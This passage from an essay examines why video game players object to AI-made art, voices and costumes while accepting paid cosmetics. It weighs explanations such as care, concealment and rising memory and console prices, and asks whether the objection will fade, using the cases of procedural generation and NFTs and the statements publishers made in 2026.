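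Bazzaz and Cooper most emphasize the complaint that nobody had cared about the game. One reviewer said AI art "comes across as insulting" regardless of whether the developer lacked the skill to make proper art or the money to hire someone. A high price doesn't suggest the same neglect, since an overpriced costume may have taken weeks of careful work.

Who benefits may help to explain why players accept procedural generation, which also saves labour. Bazzaz and Cooper cite a survey by the researcher Michael Cook, who asked people for three words they associate with it. Players and developers most often chose "random", "roguelike", "infinite" and "replayability", which describe what a game is like to play. Procedural generation can give players endless levels, while AI-made art usually replaces art they would have had anyway, so the main benefit goes to the developer. The AI uses that reviewers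 welcomed, such as characters who can hold a conversation, gave players something new.

The misspelt patch in *Battlefield 6* fits this explanation well. Anyone who had looked at it properly would have seen the mistake, so it suggests carelessness whether or not AI was responsible. One fan who complained about the man with five pistols asked who at the studio "approves these dumb af character designs", without mentioning AI. DICE answered the same complaint by writing about its pride in its craft and promising stricter quality control.

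On this view, players should tolerate AI when someone has clearly checked and corrected the results, and some say they would. A reviewer who listed shapeless blobs, extra fingers and tattoos that changed from one picture to the next was "not necessarily against using AI" but wanted somebody to "go back and quality control it". Others object even to work they can't fault, as some people did in the labelling experiments.

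The best reply is that some players use "care" to mean that developers check the work, while others use it to mean that developers make the work themselves. A reviewer of an idle game, a genre where players expect little from the graphics, would "much rather" have had the developer's own pictures, however weak. Better quality control would satisfy the critic of the changing tattoos but not this reviewer.

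Code fits this explanation. Players can't see whether a programmer took care writing it, so they have nothing to judge until bugs appear.

### Hidden AI and visible prices

Players may discover AI-made art only after paying, whereas a shop shows them the price of a costume before they buy it. Reviewers who caught a developer playing down its use of AI felt deceived, and Bazzaz and Cooper link this to the greater loss of trust when AI use is exposed. Some *Battlefield 6* players remembered the statement that nothing AI-generated would appear, so EA also broke its word if AI did make the costumes.

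Prices are less visible than this account assumes, though, because virtual currencies and loot boxes obscure what an item really costs. Buyers of *Sonic Racing: CrossWorlds* were angry that Sega broke its promise, which suggests that players resent being misled about money much as they resent being misled about AI.

Larian and Sega were open about using AI, but that did not protect them from players' anger. Steam shows the AI disclosure on the same page as the price, and according to Bazzaz and Cooper, developers complain that the label alone brings bad reviews. Players resent the use of AI for code least, even though studios can hide it most easily because Valve no longer requires them to declare it.

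Concealment is unlikely to be the original cause of the anger, because people don't mind a secret unless they object to what it hides. But it can make an existing objection much stronger, and it gives players with no strong view on AI a reason to join the backlash. DICE's reply left the main question open, so it probably did little to satisfy players who wanted to know how the costumes were made.

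### Memory prices and other harms

Some anger at AI has causes outside games. AI data centres need huge amounts of memory, which consoles and gaming PCs also use. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory in these machines, rose by 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments grew by only about 4%, so revenue per unit was about four and a half times as high as a year before. Part of that increase may come from a shift towards the more expensive kinds of memory that AI servers use, so console makers' memory costs did not necessarily rise as much.

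Memory prices are still rising. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that contract prices will rise by another 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for flash storage in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Big cloud companies can pay these prices, and TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that the two kinds of memory will take 47% of those companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

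Consoles used to get cheaper as they aged, and now they get dearer. The US prices below come mainly from 财联社's *游戏机越卖越贵，内存涨价下美国8月游戏硬件销量跌至13年同期最低* (2026), and the current price of the Xbox Series X from Tom's Hardware's *Console market craters as Xbox sales crash 33%*:

| Console | Price at launch | Price in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 without disc drive | $399 | $599 |
| PlayStation 5 with disc drive | $499 | $649 |
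| PlayStation 5 Pro | $699 | $899 |
| Xbox Series S | $299 | $499 |
| Xbox Series X | $499 | $800 |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | $450 | $500 |

In November Nintendo's president said the company would not raise the Switch 2's price again yet, according to GamesRadar+'s *No more Switch 2 price hikes yet, Nintendo president says*. Buyers have reacted to the higher prices. US console sales in August 2026 were 15% lower than a year earlier and the lowest for that month in 13 years, according to Circana figures reported by 财联社. In October Tom's Hardware reported that sales had fallen 33% for Xbox and 25% for the PlayStation 5.

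AI accounts for only part of the rise in console prices. TechRadar's *Every price rise this generation has been a test* also lists inflation, energy costs, US tariffs and the weak yen, and quotes an analyst who says Sony and Microsoft have become less willing to sell consoles at a loss. It cites TrendForce's estimate that memory now makes up 23% to 42% of the cost of a console's parts, up from about 15%. If a console's parts once cost $400, including $60 of memory, and the other parts still cost $340, memory would now have to cost about $100 to $250 to reach those shares. The extra $40 to $190 could account for much of the increase on a PlayStation 5, but probably not for the whole $300 on an Xbox Series X. Console makers also agree on memory prices months in advance, so shop prices don't yet reflect all of the recent rise.

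In the fair-pricing surveys, most people thought it fair for the grocer to pass on the higher cost of lettuce. Players may likewise excuse a console maker for passing on the higher cost of memory and be angry at AI companies instead. A studio that then advertises its use of AI seems to be siding with the industry that made their hobby more expensive.

Rising hardware prices are unlikely to be the main explanation, because players attacked the voices in *The Finals* in 2023 and the six-fingered Santa in 2024, well before the price rises of 2026. Bain's June 2026 survey also found more players warming to AI in games than cooling on it, even though hardware was getting more expensive. Memory wouldn't get noticeably cheaper if studios stopped making costumes with AI, since games account for only a tiny part of data centres' work. Environmental harm seems to matter even less to reviewers, as Bazzaz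 and Cooper found it mentioned in only a small number of reviews.

Expensive consoles may have made players who already objected to AI angrier in 2026, since people don't need an exact causal link to dislike something. But general resentment of AI would also extend to AI-written code, and there is little sign that it does.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations agree that the artist's costume should cause no special anger, apart from complaints about the price, but disagree about the other cases:

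| Explanation | $20 costume by an artist | Same costume made with AI | Free AI-made picture | Unseen AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players can't decline it | No | No | Yes | Yes, in principle |
| It wrongs the people who did the work | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The studio keeps the saving | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the game costs money |
| Nobody cared | Only if it is sloppy | Yes | Yes | Only if it causes bugs |
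| The studio hid it | No | Only if hidden | Only if hidden | Only if hidden |
| AI does harm elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What players have done | Complained about prices, and many bought | Protested when they suspected AI | Protested, even in free games | Complained little, except about bugs |

The explanation about care matches players' behaviour best. The idea that AI wrongs people fits almost as well, and fits completely if players worry about artists and actors but not programmers. The same player may hold both views, believing that a game should get an artist's attention and that artists should get the work.

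The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others. Twenty years of sales and protests show how players respond to ordinary paid cosmetics. Thousands of Steam reviews cover free AI-made content, although free games that use AI may also be worse games. The evidence on code is mostly that players haven't complained about it. The evidence is weakest for AI-made costumes sold at full price, because the suspect items in *Battlefield 6* and Call of Duty also looked wrong. Nobody seems to have tested how players respond when two identical costumes are on sale and they are told that AI made one.

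A researcher could easily test this by showing players one costume, telling half of them that an artist made it and the other half that AI did, and offering it at $20, at $10 or for free. If players were angry that the studio kept the money it saved by using AI, their anger should shrink as the price fell and disappear when the costume was free. If they were concerned for artists or wanted work made with care, a free AI-made costume would still bother them. Telling some participants that the studio had paid every artist whose work trained the model would separate complaints about consent from complaints about jobs.

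### Are the critics and the buyers the same people?

The loudest critics of AI may never have bought a costume, and the people who do buy them may not care who made them. All six explanations assume instead that the same players changed their standards, accepting paid cosmetics and then refusing AI. One critic of the *Battlefield 6* pass, quoted by Gach, claimed to understand why companies use AI but not what "type of person" would pay for the results.

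Suppose that 30 out of 100 players object to AI-made assets, 20 buy costumes, and objecting is unrelated to buying. Only six people would then do both. The other 24 critics would not be inconsistent, because they had never accepted paid cosmetics. Someone reading forums and sales reports would still conclude that "players" had embraced costumes and rejected AI.

The real overlap could be much larger. In the Comscore survey, 82% of American players had bought something inside a game in the previous year. If critics of AI do so at the same rate, about 25 of those 30 have paid for some kind of extra, though not necessarily a costume. Quantic Foundry also found slightly more hostility to AI among players who care about customisation. Such players might be expected to like costumes, so this counts slightly against there being two separate groups. But the link was very weak, and the survey did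 not cover what people had bought.

Many of the same people may object to both AI and paid extras. The players who posted the angriest *Battlefield 6* threads disliked the charge as well as the suspected AI, and some players have complained about costumes since the horse armour. Their complaints did not end the practice because enough other people kept buying. Part of the apparent contrast between the two reactions could therefore come from comparing what critics of AI say with what buyers of cosmetics do. Surveying the same players about their purchases and their opinions of both practices could measure how large that part is.

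## Will the objection fade?

Some people in the games business expect players to get used to AI-made assets, as they got used to paid cosmetics. *The best way to manage gamer unease about generative AI* (Hult, 2025) reports that Simon Davis, the founder of GOAT Gaming, argued this at a conference in Singapore in July 2025. Davis said AI would soon be an established part of gaming, and that paid extra content had caused outrage online too. He has a commercial interest in players accepting AI. He said his team could use it to make 25 million characters for its platform, a job that would otherwise take "armies of people" decades.

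The argument relies on habituation, the tendency to react less strongly to something the more often you encounter it. Each game with AI art would cause a little less anger than the last, and people who start playing now would never know anything else. Bazzaz and Cooper quote a similar claim by the design expert Don Norman, that "only time is the key to user adoption and acceptance".

Davis chose an example that suits his conclusion. People remember the outrage over horse armour partly because companies went on selling cosmetics afterwards. Anyone who looks only at practices that became normal will find that every backlash fades, so a fair test also has to include a practice that players rejected.

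### Labels when every game uses AI

Tim Sweeney of Epic Games said in a post of 26 November 2025, reprinted by TechSpot, that an AI label "makes no sense for game stores" because nearly all future games will involve AI. He accepted such labels at art exhibitions, where they show who made the work, and in marketplaces where buyers need to know what rights they are getting. Epic's own store competes with Steam and has no AI label, as PC Gamer noted in *Epic boss Tim Sweeney thinks stores like Steam should stop labelling games*.

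In June 2026 Sweeney made a different complaint, calling the label a "Scarlet Letter" that exposes a game to "a hater community trying to kill the game", according to VGC's *Epic Games CEO says it’s ‘really irresponsible’ of Steam*. He said developers must either accept that risk or give up tools their competitors use. This fits badly with his earlier argument that the label is meaningless, because if it can kill a game, many buyers evidently want the information.

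GamesRadar+ asked why so many people want to hide AI from players if using it is so normal. TweakTown reported that others replied to Sweeney on X that games are art too, so his exception for exhibitions should cover games' character designs and textures. Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn’t ‘Irresponsible’ For Having An AI Disclosure Tag* defended the label as helping people make informed purchases.

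Sweeney is right that a yes-or-no label becomes less useful as more games carry it. If 95% of games had one, it would hardly help anybody choose. But that is an argument for more detailed labels, since shoppers still want to know how much salt is in packaged food even though nearly all of it contains some. His prediction also covers all of development, while Valve now asks only about AI content that reaches players, and about half of October's new releases declared none.

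### *No Man's Sky*

Procedural generation looks like the best precedent for players coming to accept AI. After Hello Games released *No Man's Sky* in 2016, with 18 quintillion generated planets, "procedural generation" came to stand for "empty" and "soulless" content, according to Bazzaz and Cooper. Reviewers now call AI art soulless too. But years of free updates won back players' respect for both *No Man's Sky* and procedural generation.

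But players had accepted procedural generation long before 2016. Tabletop role-playing games used dice and random tables in the 1970s. *Rogue* generated its dungeons in 1980, and *Elite* used the technique in 1984 to fit a huge galaxy into a computer with very little memory. *Minecraft*, which generates its landscapes, was already one of the best-selling games in the world. Players were angry with *No Man's Sky* because one heavily advertised game had disappointed them, and Hello Games could fix that by giving them more to do. The game is a good example of a studio recovering from a bad release, but a weaker example of players getting used to something they had rejected.

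Procedural generation may also have been accepted because it extended what designers were already doing. Bazzaz and Cooper discuss Michael Cook's argument that designing any game means designing an unpredictable experience. Shuffling a pack of cards makes a game unpredictable, and so does generating a new dungeon.

### Blockchain games

Players rejected blockchain games and mostly haven't changed their minds. A blockchain is a shared digital record, and an NFT (non-fungible token) is an entry in it that shows who owns a particular digital item. From 2021, several game companies planned to sell costumes, weapons or characters as NFTs, which players could resell.

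In December 2021 Ubisoft introduced numbered helmets, trousers and guns as NFTs in its military shooter *Ghost Recon Breakpoint*. The announcement video drew so many dislikes that Ubisoft unlisted it on YouTube. By April 2022 Ubisoft had stopped adding content to the game, including NFTs. It still released a small blockchain game, *Champions Tactics*, in 2024.

The Ukrainian studio behind the shooter *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2* backed down faster. It announced NFTs in the same month as Ubisoft, including one whose owner would appear in the game as a character, but cancelled them almost at once when fans protested.

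In January 2022 the actor Troy Baker, who plays Joel in *The Last of Us*, announced a partnership with Voiceverse, a company that planned to sell AI-generated voices as NFTs. He told his followers, "You can hate. Or you can create." Later that day the anonymous researcher behind 15.ai, a free voice generator, used server logs to show that Voiceverse had made a demonstration with 15.ai and presented the voices as its own. Voiceverse apologised. Baker, who said he had wanted to help creators who couldn't afford actors, ended the partnership on 31 January, a little over two weeks after announcing it. Voiceverse closed in May 2026 after its parent company went bankrupt.

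Almost two years before the dispute over *The Finals*, Baker's critics were warning that AI voices would take work from actors. The case is therefore part of both backlashes, and it's impossible to say how much of the anger was about the tokens.

Blockchain games did attract some players. *Axie Infinity*, a Vietnamese game in which people bought creatures as NFTs, had more than two million players a day at its height in 2021. Many hoped to earn money, and most players left after the value of the game's tokens collapsed. In Quantic Foundry's 2024 survey, blockchain games were still widely disliked.

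The NFT case doesn't disprove habituation, because most players never had much chance to get used to NFTs. Valve banned NFT games from Steam in October 2021, and big publishers gave up on them early. It does show that a backlash can prevent habituation if it comes soon enough. It is probably too late for that with AI-made assets, since thousands of games already contain them.

### Why one lasted and the other didn't

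Four differences between procedural generation and blockchain items help to explain why players accepted one and rejected the other. AI-made assets resemble procedural generation in some ways and blockchain items in others:

| | Procedural generation | Blockchain items | AI-made assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What players gain | New levels and huge worlds | A chance to resell items | Usually nothing new to play with |
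| How players notice it | By playing | Companies advertise it | From labels and mistakes, or not at all |
| Can studios do without it? | Not in games built around it | Easily | Yes, but at a growing cost |
| What refusing costs players | Some of the best-liked games | Almost nothing | Little so far, more as use spreads |

The two precedents differ most clearly in their benefit to players. A numbered helmet protects a soldier no better than an ordinary one, and its owner can profit from selling it only if someone else pays more. Like the helmet, AI-made pictures and voices usually offer players little that human-made ones couldn't. Even in *Arc Raiders*, where characters name every new item aloud, actors could have recorded the lines.

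AI-made assets can go unnoticed, unlike both precedents. A company can't sell an NFT without telling buyers what it is, so protesters always had a target. But players may never notice a good AI-made texture, and they won't protest if they don't notice it, which helps AI to spread.

Studios could drop NFTs without changing anything else in their games, and nobody needed them to finish a game on time. AI is harder to give up because it saves work throughout development, and rivals have it too. Bazzaz and Cooper cite earlier interviews in which game professionals described their situation as "adapt-or-die", though some may be exaggerating.

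The more games use AI, the more a player has to give up to avoid it. Suppose a player would normally buy four new games a year but refuses any with AI-made assets. They miss about two games every five years if one in ten of the games they want contains such assets, and three or four every year if nine in ten do. Few people would keep that up, although some could switch to games they had wanted slightly less.

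### What publishers said in late 2026

Big publishers are expanding their use of AI, but most promise to keep it away from the work players care about. In October, after criticism of its plans for RE Engine, the software behind *Resident Evil*, Capcom said, "We will not implement assets generated by AI into our games." GamingBolt's *Capcom Has No Plans to Implement Generative AI Assets in RE Engine* reports that the company still wants to use AI to make development more efficient, and is exploring uses in graphics, sound and programming. Capcom's artists could therefore use AI tools every day without the company breaking its promise.

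Sega made a similar distinction two days earlier. Its executive Tsuyoshi Saito said the company used AI in publishing and office work and to generate business ideas, but was "not entrusting the creative aspects of games to AI", according to VGC's *Sega claims it’s being ‘very cautious’ about AI* (2026). A Sega committee writes guidelines and checks the company's Steam listings. Its members come from several regions because attitudes to AI differ between them. After the backlash over *Crazy Taxi*, Sega had said that it used AI only for early research on the game and for none of the art.

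Pearl Abyss, the Korean developer of *Crimson Desert*, told investors on 12 November that it would use AI more widely, for example to automate repetitive work and testing. The team making its next game, *DokeV*, used to build each game system by hand before it could judge the idea, but now uses AI to try out several designs quickly. 松本 (2026) adds in *『紅の砂漠』のPearl Abyss、AI活用を拡大へ* that the developers themselves will lead work on the main gameplay and the content.

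Take-Two, which owns Rockstar, has used its restraint with AI as a selling point. Its chief executive, Strauss Zelnick, said in August that the company used AI, and that he expected it to improve games noticeably without making them much cheaper or replacing anyone's creativity (3DM's *《GTA6》母公司CEO：人工智能不会取代任何人* (2026)). In November he argued that AI had made it easier to produce assets but not hits, which remain "the purview of human beings" (Gamereactor's *Take-Two CEO* (2026)). After *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out, players rediscovered his earlier statement that generative AI had played no part in making it, and began arguing about AI again, according to 稲川's *『GTA6』開発に生成AIは「一切関与していない」* (2026). The game's record sales show that a blockbuster can still succeed without AI-made assets, at least if its publisher can afford one of the largest teams in the industry.

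Ubisoft has the most openly ambitious plans for generative AI. On 19 November it announced Motherbrain, a subsidiary for generative AI in gameplay. In the same results it confirmed 166 job cuts in Montréal and Québec City (Takahashi, 2026, *Ubisoft beats 6-month bookings guidance but lays off more devs*). Ubisoft didn't connect the two, but players did, and criticised the company for both.

Promises about AI are also hard to keep when other companies do some of the work. In October the British studio Creative Assembly admitted that it had not watched an outside developer closely enough, after it temporarily stopped selling the Complete Edition of *Total War: Shogun 2* because of poor quality. The studio was still investigating whether the edition contained AI-made material, according to *「外部開発から目を離していた」Creative Assembly、一時販売停止の『トータルウォー：ショーグン２ コンプリートエディション』について非を認める* (すずきり, 2026).

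These publishers evidently think players still object. Capcom would have no reason to rule out AI-made assets if it expected customers not to care. However, the companies give up little by making these promises while the tools are still improving, and none has said how long its promise will last.

### AI as something to play with

Players might come to accept generative AI, as they did procedural generation, if it gives them something they couldn't have had before. Ubisoft is trying this with *Teammates*, an experimental shooter in which players give spoken orders to two robot companions. Ubisoft's Motherbrain studio grew out of the *Teammates* team and is working on characters who remember the player and on AI "game masters" that manage a large world. Gamereactor's *Ubisoft founds Motherbrain, a studio dedicated to generative AI in games* (2026) notes that Ubisoft has given no date for releasing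 any of this in a commercial game.

Some popular games already include a little generative AI. *Fortnite* players could talk to an AI Darth Vader, and *Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese martial-arts game that attracted millions of players in late 2025, uses a language model to let players chat with some minor characters. Sega's online game *Phantasy Star Online 2: New Genesis* also answers players' messages with AI. That is hard to reconcile with Saito's assurance about creative work, since writers used to write characters' replies.

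In all three games the conversations are an extra, and people would still play without them. A few smaller games depend on a model, including the storytelling game with the rude king that a Steam reviewer praised, but no hit comparable to *Minecraft* or *No Man's Sky* seems to yet. Even if one appeared, players might welcome its talking characters and still object to AI-made costumes. Bazzaz and Cooper conclude that developers should use AI for what players need and not to make development cheaper. Following that advice would rule out many of the uses that studios want most.

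### Why it may fade

A better argument than Davis's is that the objection can fade even if players never come to like AI-made assets. They only have to stop refusing games that contain them, and most players say they would already buy such games. As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes that reveal the use of AI, and as more studios use it, players who avoid it will miss more good games.

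*Roblox*, where users build games for each other, may indicate whether the objection will fade. Takahashi (2026), in *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI*, reports that more than 80% of the platform's 100 most-played games in October 2026 had used AI to speed up their creation. Many *Roblox* players are children, who may carry their habits into adulthood. But the figure comes from the company's own earnings report, and "used AI" could mean help with code, which players rarely mind. The figure also doesn't show whether players knew that AI had been used.

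A Japanese trade association found that every online game developer it surveyed used generative AI, according to VGC. The survey left out console and PC games, where the backlash has been strongest.

### Why it may last

The objection to AI is partly about other people's jobs, unlike the complaint about horse armour. Players can get used to a price, but each round of layoffs gives people who worry about artists another reason to object. Better models may even worry them more, because they let studios replace more artists.

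Some players also know the argument that people will get used to AI art, and are trying to prove it wrong. They give negative reviews to games they enjoyed because they don't want AI art to become normal, and people rarely campaign like this against something they are getting used to.

The disputes haven't died down either. In September 2026, three years after *The Finals*, the head of the Japanese studio Level-5 apologised for using generative AI in a presentation of new *Yo-kai Watch* and *Professor Layton* games, after what GamesRadar+'s *I deeply apologize* called a "global backlash". The argument over *Battlefield 6* costumes came a month later. Refusing AI may also stay easy for a long time, because a player needs only a few good games a year and thousands come out without an AI disclosure.

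Players will probably still disapprove of generative AI after they stop refusing to buy games that use it. Many people still dislike paid shortcuts and $70 prices but pay anyway. If AI follows the same pattern, players will first tolerate retouched textures and minor voice lines, while continuing to object to careless images and the replacement of well-known actors. The promises publishers made this autumn offer one way to check this. If Capcom starts putting AI-made assets in its games and sales hold up, other publishers will have much less reason to avoid them.
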